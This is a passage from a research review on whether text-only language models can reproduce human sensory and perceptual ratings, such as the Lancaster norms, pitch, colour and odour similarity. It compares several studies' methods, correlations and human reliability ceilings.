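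Finally, they fitted a straight line relating the 18 gains to how visual each dimension is. It explained 70% of the variance in the gains from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini. Touch ratings also improved, which they attributed to knowledge spreading between related senses. Lynott and colleagues likewise found that words rated high for touch tend to be rated high for vision, since most things people can touch are also visible.

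The analysis is clever but a weak test of the effect of images, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than images. Outside estimates put GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and GPT-4 at about 1.76 trillion. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the companies disclose too little to isolate the effect of images. A larger model that had learned more about physical objects from text alone would also improve most on concreteness, imageability and touch.

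One of the 18 points is vision itself, whose correlation with vision is 1 by definition, so it sits far from the others and can pull the line towards it. The measure also ignores the sign of the correlation. Interoception therefore ranks as the fifth most visual dimension, even though Lynott and colleagues found that words with strong interoception tend to be weak on vision. One could reply that a model with information about what can be seen also has some information about what can't. The Google result is much less certain, since the 95% confidence interval for its slope runs from 0.04 to 0.82.

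Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later Chinese model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They say this supports their main conclusion, because DeepSeek-V3 also did worse on the senses and the body. But DeepSeek-V3 trained on text, so if it also matches GPT-4 on the visual dimensions, GPT-4 didn't need images to reach that level.

### The checks on the result

Concreteness could have distorted the comparison, because models may capture the sensory qualities of abstract words better than those of concrete words. Xu and colleagues recalculated every correlation with concreteness held constant. The new correlations closely followed the old ones (0.93), so the pattern held. They also sorted the words into groups of 100 by concreteness and found no overall link between concreteness and how well the models' ratings agreed with people's, though agreement on the senses may have been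 higher for more concrete words.

The results might also have depended on the particular questions, so Xu and colleagues gave the models questions from other published norms, such as how strongly people associate a thing with taste or how easily they can grasp it. For touch, GPT-4's correlation with people was 0.76 on the Lancaster norms and 0.88 on the related norm. Most other results were also similar, although Gemini's correlation for arousal fell from 0.66 to 0.15. The successes therefore mostly held up under different questions, but the check covered only dimensions on which a model had already correlated above 0.6 with people, so it leaves open whether better questions would have improved the weaker results.

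They also considered whether the chatbots could have gained some sensory knowledge from the people who corrected and rated their answers during training. They think the effect was small, because this stage of training penalises a model for moving far from what it learned from text. As with images, they could not check this in models whose training is secret.

They could have discussed memorisation further, although it doesn't easily explain why the senses came out worse. Both norms had been public since 2019, and *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) describes researchers training models on the Lancaster ratings directly, but memorised answers would probably have raised the scores on both norms.

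### What the Lancaster question measures

In the Lancaster survey, people saw a phrase such as "To what extent do you experience THUNDER" and rated each sense from 0 to 5. Hearing was the highest-rated sense for both "thunder" and "mockery". The ratings measure which senses people use to experience something, but not what the experience is like. For example, people rated "lemon" 4.45 for taste, which shows that lemons have a strong taste but not that they are sour.

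An oboe and a flute would presumably both score near the top for hearing and near zero for smell, so a model could reproduce every Lancaster rating and still be wrong about which one sounds more nasal. A model that rates "vineyard" too high for taste might also still describe the taste of wine well. Xu and colleagues' results therefore bear on timbre only indirectly, through the general claim that sensory knowledge is hard to get from text.

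The ratings also vary widely between senses, averaging 2.90 for vision but only 0.32 for taste and 0.39 for smell. A rank correlation for taste therefore depends partly on the order of thousands of words that have little to do with taste. Conde and colleagues found that ordinary correlations, which give more weight to the few words with high ratings, were considerably better than rank correlations for taste and smell. Xu and colleagues used rank correlations, but they also compared models with pairs of people. This partly makes up for the problem, because it lowers people's agreement in the same way.

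### Later studies with the same ratings

Several groups have since repeated the test on the Lancaster senses. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, asked four OpenAI models to rate 3,611 familiar words, ten times each. As a benchmark, they split the human raters at random into two groups of ten and correlated the groups' averages. These are the rank correlations for three of the models:

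| Sense | Two groups of people | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.781 | 0.535 | 0.713 | 0.694 |
| Taste | 0.474 | 0.387 | 0.474 | 0.479 |
| Touch | 0.757 | -0.098 | 0.697 | 0.604 |
| Interoception | 0.707 | 0.549 | 0.660 | 0.725 |
| Smell | 0.562 | 0.257 | 0.574 | 0.575 |
| Vision | 0.696 | 0.360 | 0.690 | 0.439 |

The table helps to explain why GPT-4 seemed weakest on hearing. Its correlation with people's ratings was higher for hearing than for any other sense, but people agree most about hearing, so the benchmark was higher too. Its correlation for taste was much lower but still equalled the benchmark, because people agree so little about the taste of most words.

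The benchmark is lenient because it comes from comparing two groups of ten people, whereas Lee and colleagues compared the models with averages of at least 20. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a correlation of 0.474 between two groups of ten implies a reliability of 0.64 for all 20 together. The highest correlation a model could be expected to reach is then about 0.80 for taste, and about 0.94 for hearing. These figures are rough, since the formula assumes ordinary correlations, but they suggest that GPT-4 had plenty of room to improve on both senses. This gives some support to the view that missing senses matter, because GPT-4 seemed to match people on taste only when compared with small, noisy groups of raters.

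Lee and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of extra senses from that of size. They compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which handles audio and video as well as images and which they reasoned was probably about as large. GPT-4o did no better on hearing and much worse on vision. Conde and colleagues, who tested eight models, also found that image-trained models were no better than the others on vision. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size or training data, so this comparison can't fully separate the two effects either, but it goes against Xu and colleagues' reading of their regression.

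Lee and colleagues counted 204 cases in which a model's rating differed greatly from people's, and in 154 of them the model's rating was too high. GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave "nostril" a high rating for smell, although people don't experience a nostril by smelling it. They rated "clothier" high for touch, apparently because clothiers handle cloth. They also rated "vineyard" fairly high for taste and smell, while people mostly thought of how it looks. When asked a follow-up question, the model cited the taste of grapes and wine.

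Lee and colleagues attribute such mistakes to loose associations between words and suspect that a lack of grounding causes some of them. They also think the models' answer for "vineyard" may be better than people's, because a vineyard does have a smell that raters overlooked. The models' mistake here was to include too much sensory detail, which is hard to call a failure of perception.

Some errors can have little to do with a lack of senses. Conde and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, rated "lemon" 0.01 for taste, while GPT-4o rated it 4.49, almost exactly the human average. Neither model has tasted a lemon, and Gemma's training text surely mentioned that lemons are sour. Conde and colleagues kept the original wording, "how much you experience", which may have led Gemma to answer for itself, though they don't test this. They still suggest that the models' weaker results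 for the senses may come from their lack of bodies. Hollander (2025) suggests the same in *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models*, after giving models the original Lancaster instructions.

All of these models are now old. Xu and colleagues collected the OpenAI ratings in May and June 2023, and an early version of their paper, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), came out at about the same time. They also tested Gemini 1.0. The newest model that Lee and colleagues tested dates from July 2024. The correlation with people's touch ratings rose from none for GPT-3.5 to 0.697 for GPT-4, so any particular gap may have closed since these studies.

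In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) accept that text alone conveys the senses poorly and that images help. They point out that the study does not show what training on sound or smell would add. Vision may dominate people's concepts so much that the other senses contribute little beyond it, and they suggest testing this with models of hearing built from large collections of recordings. They also ask how much sensory information language already contains. If it contains a great deal, learning from words is harder to separate from learning from the senses, and a model trained only on text could still learn much of what listeners know about sound.

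## The view that text carries most of what a rating needs

A text-trained model has no senses, but it learns from text written by people who do. Wine critics, piano tuners, perfume sellers and novelists describe what they perceive, and their descriptions show which qualities go together and which exclude one another. If those patterns are regular enough, a model could learn how qualities relate without sensing them, and those relations might be most of what it needs to rate them.

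### How relations between qualities leave traces in text

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in word embedding models. These simple language models represent each word as a list of numbers and learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. The paper's main example is the months of the year. Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months appear together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the calendar.

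The invented scores below show why this is enough to produce a circle. Each score measures how much more or less often the names of two seasons appear in the same passage than they would by chance.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 3 | 1 | -1 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 3 | 1 | -1 |
| Autumn | -1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Winter | 1 | -1 | 1 | 3 |

If each row is a season's position, the distance between two seasons is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. Spring and summer differ by 2, -2, -2 and 2, so they are 4 apart. Spring and autumn differ by 4, 0, -4 and 0, so they are 5.66 apart. All neighbouring seasons are 4 apart and all opposite ones are 5.66 apart. These are the side and diagonal of a square, so the four seasons lie at equal intervals around a circle in the right order, although the scores contain nothing about weather.

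Karkada and colleagues proved a general version of this and found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. The months still formed a circle after they deleted every sentence that mentions two months together, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year. By the same logic, a model could learn that lemon smells more like grapefruit than like leather without reading a comparison of the three.

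The theory applies to words for which the chance of appearing together depends on one underlying quantity, such as the date. Instrument names appear together for many reasons besides how the instruments sound. Oboes and bassoons appear together in lists of woodwinds, and violins and pianos in the titles of sonatas, so the names of two instruments can often appear together even if the instruments don't sound alike.

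### Whether relations are enough

This doesn't answer Harnad's objection that a reader who knows words only through other words never learns what any of them refers to. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, replies that philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about how much a word's meaning depends on contact with the world. According to one theory, conceptual role semantics, a word gets most or all of its meaning from its relations to other words and its role in people's reasoning. Pavlick gives the example of "the first baby born on 1st July 2037", a phrase that people understand although it doesn't yet refer to anyone.

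Pavlick argues that even if meaning requires contact with the world, the contact can be second-hand. Her readers learn from the paper that "Jean Pavlick" is her grandmother. Almost none of them have met Jean Pavlick, but the name still refers to her, because Pavlick, who told them about her, has. A model that reads what sighted people write about red is in much the same position.

This is a good argument about reference but a weaker one about ratings. Readers of the paper know whom the name refers to, but all they know about her is that she is "lovely", not how tall she is or what her voice sounds like. Similarly, a model can use "oboe" to refer to oboes while having only the information about their sound that people have written down.

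Pavlick also describes a test that doesn't require choosing a theory of meaning. If concepts learned from text have the same relations to one another as concepts learned through the senses, then a few known matches between the two should be enough to work out the rest, just as someone who knows where north and east are can work out south and west. Pavlick and a colleague tried this with colour words. After seeing examples of the primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of pink and red, the largest models named distant colours such as navy better than chance, but far from perfectly. Harnad might accept this result, since he also thought that a small set of grounded words could support the others.

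Pavlick argues that it is still an open question whether text is enough, and that researchers can't settle it from a model's scores, good or bad, until they know how the model produces its answers.

### Text as a lower bound

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how much information about perception text contains. They imagine an explorer who lands on a planet whose inhabitants have vanished, leaving only a huge archive of writing, and ask how much of the inhabitants' perception the explorer could reconstruct. A language model trained only on text can stand in for the explorer. If its judgements correlate with people's at 0.8, the text must contain enough information to reach that correlation.

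The score is a lower bound on the information in text, because the model may not have extracted all of it. Marjieh and colleagues add that people's experience of language goes beyond writing, and that people presumably learn in more ways than by predicting words. A high score is therefore evidence of what language contains, while a low score could mean that the information is missing, that the model didn't learn it or that the prompt didn't elicit it.

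The argument also holds only if the score comes from language alone. Physical measurements in the prompt, human ratings the model has already seen and training on images could each raise the score above what language supplies, so it would no longer be a lower bound. Marjieh and colleagues' study has all three problems to some degree.

### Similarity ratings in six domains

Marjieh and colleagues asked three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli from 0 to 1. Each prompt described the data and the task in one sentence each, listed three pairs with the ratings people had given them, and ended with a new pair whose rating was left blank. They averaged ten answers for each pair and correlated the averages with human ratings.

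| Domain | Stimuli | Best correlation | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | 0.92 (GPT-4) | 0.95 |
| Loudness | 8 tones, 71.1 to 74.6 decibels | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) | unknown |
| Colour | 14 colours of the spectrum | 0.84 (GPT-4) | unknown |
| Consonants | 16 speech sounds | 0.57 (GPT-4) | 0.63 |
| Taste | 10 substances and mixtures | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) | unknown |
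| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) | unknown |

Some of these figures differ from those in an earlier version of the paper, where Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) reported 0.89 for colour and reliabilities of 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants. The Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 turns 0.90 into 0.95 and 0.46 into 0.63, so the later reliabilities appear to be the earlier ones corrected for splitting the raters into halves. The change matters most for consonants, because GPT-4's 0.57 is above the old reliability but below the new one.

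Both versions describe GPT-4 as on par with people for pitch and consonants. A fairer standard is the human ceiling, the square root of the reliability, which is about 0.97 for pitch and 0.79 for consonants. GPT-4 comes close to this ceiling for pitch but falls well short for consonants.

For loudness and taste, the human data record how often people mistook one stimulus for another, and Marjieh and colleagues calculated similarity from these records. Suppose people identify each of two tones correctly 60% of the time and mistake each for the other 20% of the time. Multiplying the two error rates gives 0.04, multiplying the two success rates gives 0.36, and the square root of 0.04 / 0.36 is a similarity of 0.33. So for taste, the models were predicting which flavours people confuse, and that isn't quite the question in the prompt.

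### The pitch spiral and the colour wheel

The models' ratings also matched some finer details of human perception. Two notes generally sound less alike the further apart they are, but notes an octave apart, where one has twice the frequency of the other, sound unusually similar. Marjieh and colleagues averaged the models' ratings for each interval and found a clear spike in similarity at 12 semitones, which is an octave.

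They then used multidimensional scaling, which arranges items as points so that similar ones are close together. The models' pitch ratings produced a spiral that makes one full turn per octave, so each note lies directly above the same note an octave lower. Psychologists have long used this spiral to describe how people hear pitch. GPT-4's colour ratings produced the colour wheel.

*Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) looked for similar shapes inside smaller open models such as LLaMA-3-8B. The study gave the models short prompts about a colour, tone, taste or emotion and recorded their internal state at each layer, or successive stage of processing. The states for colours formed a circle and those for pitches an arc, while taste was noisier than the other domains. The match with human judgements was generally weak in the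 early layers, best in the middle ones and weaker again near the output, so a model's answer may not reflect all the perceptual information in its middle layers. Singh and Chopra warn that a matching shape is not evidence of human-like perception.

### What the prompts gave away

Marjieh and colleagues specified colours by hex code, the six-character code that web pages use. In #FF0000, for example, the first two characters set red to its maximum and the rest set green and blue to zero. The code is a set of physical coordinates, so a model could calculate how far apart two colours are without knowing how either looks. Similarly, a model given the frequencies of two tones could match much of the human data on pitch with the simple rule that closer frequencies sound more alike.

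To test whether GPT-4's colour ratings depended on arithmetic on the hex codes, Marjieh and colleagues replaced the codes with the nearest standard colour names, such as "bitter lime" and "vivid gamboge". The correlation with people's ratings fell only from 0.84 to 0.79, even though two of the 14 colours now shared the name "red". Ratings based on images of the colours reached 0.77, though the image prompts contained no example ratings, which probably lowered the score. The researchers also asked 17 people to describe the colours in their own words and gave GPT-4 only the descriptions, which still produced a correlation of 0.53. Arithmetic on the codes therefore explains little of the success with colour.

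For pitch, Marjieh and colleagues randomly shifted every frequency by a tenth of a semitone, so that the numbers no longer matched any standard table of notes. GPT-4's correlation with people's ratings rose slightly, from 0.92 to 0.95. They suggest that the exact frequencies had led the models to rate notes an octave apart as more similar than people do. One might expect this from a model trained on text about octaves in music theory.

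The three example ratings are a smaller concern. They could show a model how steeply similarity falls with distance. That would help most with loudness, where they make up three of only 28 pairs, but not much with the 300 pairs of tones.

Memorisation is also unlikely to explain the pattern. The colour, loudness, taste and timbre data were published before the models were trained, so they may have been in the training data. But the models did best on the pitch data, which were new, and worst on the published taste and timbre data.

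GPT-4's training on images is harder to rule out as an explanation for its scores. It beat the other models' average by 0.15 for colour, but also by 0.16 for pitch and taste, which suggests that it had learned more from text. Still, its 0.84 for colour is not strictly a lower bound on what can be learned from language. The text-trained models, which all scored above 0.6, give a safer figure.

### Why timbre came last

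For the three domains at the top of the table, the prompt can include a physical quantity, whereas the models had to compare instruments by name. Names alone don't explain the instruments' low score, because colour names did almost as well as hex codes. Colour names are plentiful, and people use them mostly to say what something looks like. An instrument's name is associated with its shape, family, repertoire and players as well as its sound, and a model comparing a French horn with a trombone can draw on any of these.

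The human data may also account for some of the gap between 0.42 and a perfect score. The timbre set combines dissimilarity judgements from five earlier publications, in which 1,217 people judged particular recordings, whereas the model had to guess what a typical example sounds like, as ChatGPT did when it rated the bassoon. Without a reliability estimate, one can't say how much of the gap is noise in the human ratings.

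Similarity is also easier to predict than the ratings in the ChatGPT experiment. Judging that an oboe resembles an English horn requires only information about how close the two are, but rating the oboe 4 for "nasal" also requires placing it on a scale that people use in their own way.

### Naming colours in English and Russian

Russian has two basic words for blue, *siniy* for darker shades and *goluboy* for lighter ones. Marjieh and colleagues used this to test whether the language of the prompt changes a model's answers. They gave GPT-4 the hex codes of 330 standard colour chips and asked it, in English and then in Russian, to choose a name for each from a list of 15. They then compared its choices with those of 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers.

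The measure of agreement was the adjusted Rand index, which compares two ways of sorting the same items into groups and gives 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. GPT-4 scored 0.59 in English and 0.54 in Russian, and the older models scored lower in both languages. Two groups of English speakers in different experiments agreed at about 0.73 to 0.75. GPT-4 separated the two Russian blues. Its usual name was *siniy* for 18 chips and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for people. But in English it called 46 chips turquoise, compared with 15 for people.

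Since the hex codes were the same in both languages, the difference must come from the words. Marjieh and colleagues suggest that language may alter perception, or that the two languages may divide the same perceptual space differently. Either way, the experiment is their paper's clearest support for the view that text carries what people know, because naming is a convention and text is full of examples of it.

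### Smell

English speakers write much less about smell than about colour. *AromaGen* (2026), a paper on generating scents with language models, reports that a search of about 2.97 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text for words such as "odor" and "fragrance" found 92,120 sentences. If a sentence averages 25 tokens, those sentences make up less than a tenth of one percent of the text.

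In *Predicting natural language descriptions of mono-molecular odorants*, Gutiérrez, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2018) combined people's ratings of the smell of single molecules on a few general descriptions with the relations between words in ordinary text. This let them predict ratings on other descriptions, with an accuracy above 0.5 for up to 70 of them.

The broadest test of current models is *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026). It put 1,010 questions to 21 model configurations and scored the responses against answers from existing research on smell. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 64.4%. The table shows the best score any configuration got on each task when the prompt named the chemicals.

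| Task | Options | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a molecule has a smell | 2 | 92.0% |
| Main description of its smell | 4 | 80.0% |
| Which of two molecules smells stronger | 2 | 74.9% |
| Which of two molecules smells more pleasant | 2 | 74.9% |
| Which food or other source a set of molecules comes from | 4 | 80.0% |
| How similar two mixtures smell | 4 | 35.0% |
| All descriptions that apply to a molecule | 138 | 42.2% |
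| Which smell receptors a molecule activates | 4 to 10 | 52.8% |

The last two scores give partial credit and penalise wrong answers. Where models also gave numerical ratings, the best correlations with people's ratings were about 0.55 for intensity, 0.60 for pleasantness and 0.35 for the similarity of mixtures.

Makri and colleagues asked every question twice, once with the chemical's name and once with a code that spells out its atoms and bonds. Every configuration did better with names, by 2.4 to 18.9 percentage points and about 7 on average. They conclude that the models mostly rely on what people have written about named chemicals and reason little from structure. The gap was small for several of the strongest models, but this could be because they can work out the name from the code.

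Giving a model more time to reason added at most about 2 points, whereas earlier chemistry tests found large gains. This fits the idea that text contains little information about smell, since extra reasoning can't supply facts a model never read.

Text in different languages may contain different information about sensory qualities. Makri and colleagues translated the 138 descriptions and combined one model's answers across 21 languages. The model scored 0.83 at separating right descriptions from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 for its best single language family. Some of that gain would come from averaging over more answers, whatever the languages.

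The models failed on mixtures because they judged them by their ingredients. For pairs of similar-smelling mixtures, accuracy was about 85% when the two shared many molecules but close to zero when they shared few. People often find that two mixtures smell alike even when they have no molecules in common.

Models seem to know much more about the smell of things that people talk about. In *Learning Perceptual Geometry of Natural Odor Mixtures from LLM-Derived Descriptors*, Pashakhanloo and Murthy (2026) used a database of about 1,200 foods and drinks and the molecules each gives off. They gave a small language model only each item's name and asked for ten adjectives describing its smell. They then trained a separate program to predict from the molecules which items the language model had described similarly.

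On foods left out of the training, the program's predictions correlated with the language model's descriptions at 0.545, compared with 0.292 for counting shared molecules. The program still reached 0.432 on pairs of foods that shared no molecules, because it had learned that different molecules can play similar roles. The adjectives must therefore contain information about chemistry that the prompt did not mention.

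No person smelled anything for this study, so the correlations show only that chemistry can predict a language model's descriptions. Pashakhanloo and Murthy did compare what the program had learned about single molecules with odour labels from people. The match was 0.57 for the 20 molecules it had estimated most consistently, and near zero when they shuffled the molecules. Training on descriptions of smell or taste produced a better match than training on descriptions of texture or appearance, so the adjectives did not just indicate the kind of food.

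They also found that the language model described foods more consistently than single molecules, probably because people write about foods in many more contexts. Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues (2026) report results consistent with this in *Odor Maps from the LLM-Derived Similarity Scores*. They asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the similarity of 160 odorants, many of them known by chemical names such as "cis-3-hexenol". The ratings correlated at only 0.332 with profiles from a 1985 study in which more than 100 people rated the odorants on 146 descriptions. A map of 75 essential oils, based on the same kind of ratings, looked much more sensible, with rose near jasmine, lemon near grapefruit and sandalwood near cedarwood. But the researchers had no human ratings of the oils, and "floral", "citrus" and "woody" are standard categories in writing about perfume, so the map may show only that the model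 has learned those categories.

People's descriptions may also leave out much of a smell. In *Sniff AI* (2024), participants described scents in their own words and a language model tried to identify them. Makri and colleagues report that it succeeded 27.5% of the time and was biased towards familiar scents such as lemon and peppermint. The model may have used the descriptions badly, but the descriptions may also have been too vague to identify the scents.

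### Concepts learned from predicting words

A model's ratings depend on the prompt as well as on the information the model has learned. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave models descriptions of things, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had them supply the word instead of a rating. They used base models, which are trained only to predict the next word, with no further training on people's feedback. With 24 worked examples in the prompt, LLaMA3-70B, the largest model they analysed closely, gave the exact word 89% of the time.

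They then used the model's internal state after each description to calculate scores for features such as each animal's speed. They compared these scores with human ratings for 52 combinations of category and feature. The median rank correlation was 0.817, and 48 of the 52 correlations were above 0.5. This is strong evidence that text alone carries a great deal of what people use when they rate things. However, the features include size and speed, which people can put into words much more easily than the sound of an oboe.

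The model did worse on a task that used pictures. People had looked at three objects and chosen the odd one out, and the model's internal states predicted their choice 52.4% of the time. That is just over halfway between the 33.3% expected from guessing and the 67.7% ceiling set by agreement between people. The model did worst on the choices that people seemed to make mainly by colour or texture. Xu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that such information may be hard to learn from language, or absent from it.

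This is consistent with the colour wheel because the two tasks need different knowledge. A model can learn from text how red relates to orange without learning the colour of an object in a particular photograph. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) similarly explains a difference between people's similarity judgements of images and of their captions. The two sets largely agreed, but the image judgements probably also reflected visual detail that the captions left out.

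## The view that the rating task misreports what the model knows

On a third view, a model's ratings misreport what it has learned, whereas the view that models lack senses and the view that text is rich but uneven both treat the ratings as a fair record. A small Google model rated "lemon" 0.01 for taste, yet it could almost certainly write that lemons are sour. On this third view, the knowledge is lost between the model's internal state and the digit it prints, and a better question, a better way of reading the answer or some extra training could recover it.

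### Turning probabilities into a rating

A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, including each digit on a rating scale. Researchers can turn these probabilities into a rating by taking the most likely digit, drawing a digit at random according to the probabilities, or multiplying each digit by its probability and adding up the results. *Don't Ask* (2026) compares all three methods on 32,000 answers in which models rated themselves from 0 to 9.

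A model's rating can be taken as its likeliest digit or as the average of the possible digits weighted by their probabilities, and the choice can matter a good deal. In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) asked three OpenAI models to rate metaphors such as "Evolution is a lottery". For that one, GPT-3.5 gave the digit 2 a probability of 0.768, 3 a probability of 0.195 and 1 a probability of 0.037, so the weighted rating is 2.158. If another metaphor got 0.52 for 2 and 0.48 for 3, the likeliest digit would still be 2, but the weighted rating would be 2.48. Recording only the likeliest digit would lose that difference. Conde and colleagues found that the weighted rating generally matched people's ratings of words better than the single digit did.

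Models also use scales differently from people. In the same study, people rated "bicycle" 6.81 for concreteness and "bid" 3.42. GPT-4o exaggerated the difference, with 7 and 2.96. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, gave 4.73 and 4.50, which preserved the order but reduced the gap from 3.39 points to 0.23. Uniform compression does not change the correlation, but when answers are this close together, small errors can easily reorder them and rounding can make them identical.

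The same thing happens when researchers use models to simulate survey respondents. According to *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), models asked directly for numbers tend to give typical answers, and their answers vary far less than people's. Researchers can instead let the model answer in words and then convert the words to a position on the scale.

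### Chat windows and ambiguous words

Mangiaterra and colleagues collected every set of ratings twice, in independent sessions. The two sets had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 when they used OpenAI's programming interface with the temperature at zero. The correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.91 when they used one of the same models, GPT-4o-mini, in the ordinary ChatGPT window.

Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, prefer the programming interface to the chat window and advise researchers to ask for each rating in a separate query. Researchers who do put a list of items in one query can have the model rate it twice, in different orders. A correlation below 0.96 between the two sets of ratings suggests that the answers influenced one another.

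The ChatGPT experiment on instruments did neither. But random variation between chats can't explain most of its mismatches. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of 46 chats a reliability of 0.94, based on the median correlation of 0.26 between two chats. Wording or format that distorted the ratings in every chat the same way could still explain some of the mismatches.

The wording of the task can also leave unclear what the model should rate. "Horn" could mean an orchestral instrument, a car's warning signal or part of a cow. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Trott and Bergen (2026) had people rate 112 ambiguous words, each in four sentences, on the Lancaster scales for the senses and body parts. Comparing the results with the Lancaster ratings suggested that people who see a word alone mostly rate its dominant meaning, such as "table" as furniture rather than rows of data.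 GPT-4 rated the same words in their sentences, and its rank correlations with people ranged from 0.45 to 0.75. Its ratings matched people's more closely for the senses than for actions, but people also agreed with one another more about the senses.

### Rating words and listing their properties

Comparing ratings with another task shows how much a model's apparent knowledge depends on the question. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models on two kinds of task that psychologists had already given to people. The models listed whatever properties came to mind for a word, and they rated words on named dimensions.

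The first listing experiment used 293 abstract nouns, with four properties listed for each. The example in the prompt was "sympathy", with the properties "hug" (something people can sense), "friends" (social), "joy" (an internal state) and "sun" (only an association). Chlapanis and colleagues used a language model to sort every property into these four categories. For each category, they correlated the models' share of properties with people's across all the nouns, then averaged the four correlations. A model therefore scored well if it listed the same kinds of property as people did for the same words, even if the properties themselves were different.

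No model came close to people. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a correlation of 0.375, while Chlapanis and colleagues estimate the human ceiling at 0.97. In a second experiment with other words and categories, the best score was 0.37 and the ceiling was 0.92. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. In the first experiment, about a third of the properties people gave were internal states, compared with 13.5% of GPT-5.4's. Associations made up 45% of GPT-5.4's properties and 26% of people's.

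Sorting properties into categories requires judgement, which could have lowered these scores. When two of the researchers sorted a sample by hand, they agreed on only 69% of it. Replacing the model's categories with their own barely changed the correlations, but the people who sorted the original data may have sorted differently from both the model and the researchers. The second experiment reduces most of this concern, because the model agreed with the original coders' categories 69% of the time, more often than two human coders had agreed with each other, and the gap between models and people was still large.

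In the rating task, the models scored 751 nouns on 14 dimensions by rating their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion." Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation of 0.76 against a ceiling of about 0.87. That ceiling is the correlation expected between two panels of human raters, so a model with no noise could reach about 0.93, the square root of 0.87. Measured against 0.93, the best model's shortfall is about 0.17 instead of 0.11, which is still much smaller than in the listing task.

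The two tasks used different words, so Chlapanis and colleagues also compared the tasks on the 93 words and three categories they shared. The models averaged 78% of the human ceiling for rating and 32% for listing. Models can evidently recover how people relate words to the senses, emotions and other people when a question names the dimension, but they use this information much less when they answer freely.

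This complicates the idea that ratings understate what a model knows, because here the ratings gave the more favourable results. A model that scores well on ratings may not show the same knowledge when it describes something in its own words. The gap is probably smaller for instruments than for words like "justice". In the second experiment, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53 on concrete words, though the ceiling for those was also 0.92.

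Small changes to the listing prompt could raise or lower the scores. Telling the models to recall moments when they had "personally experienced" the word lowered the match with people for all three models tested, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.26 to 0.16. Telling them to write the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.27 to 0.34 and left GPT-5.4's almost unchanged.

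### Results on each group of dimensions

Chlapanis and colleagues grouped the 14 dimensions into five components. The sensory component covers colour, taste and smell, touch, visual form and sound. The motor component contains only self-motion, and the social component is also a single dimension. The internal component covers emotion, thought, morality and polarity, and the magnitude component covers space, quantity and time. The table shows the average correlation with people's ratings for nine of the models.

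| Model | All 14 | Sensory | Motor | Internal | Social | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | -0.16 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
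| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.30 | -0.09 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

The leading models did best on the sensory component, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.89. Xu and colleagues had found that models from 2023 did worse on the senses than on general features. The two studies used different words and questions, so progress doesn't explain all of the difference. Still, it is hard to argue that models in general fail at rating how strongly a word relates to the senses. Like the Lancaster ratings, though, these scores don't cover what a sensation is like.

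Model size affected the sensory scores much more than the internal and social scores. The sensory score for Gemma, a family of open models from Google, rose from -0.09 with 4 billion parameters to 0.70 with 27 billion, and Llama's rose from -0.16 to 0.73.

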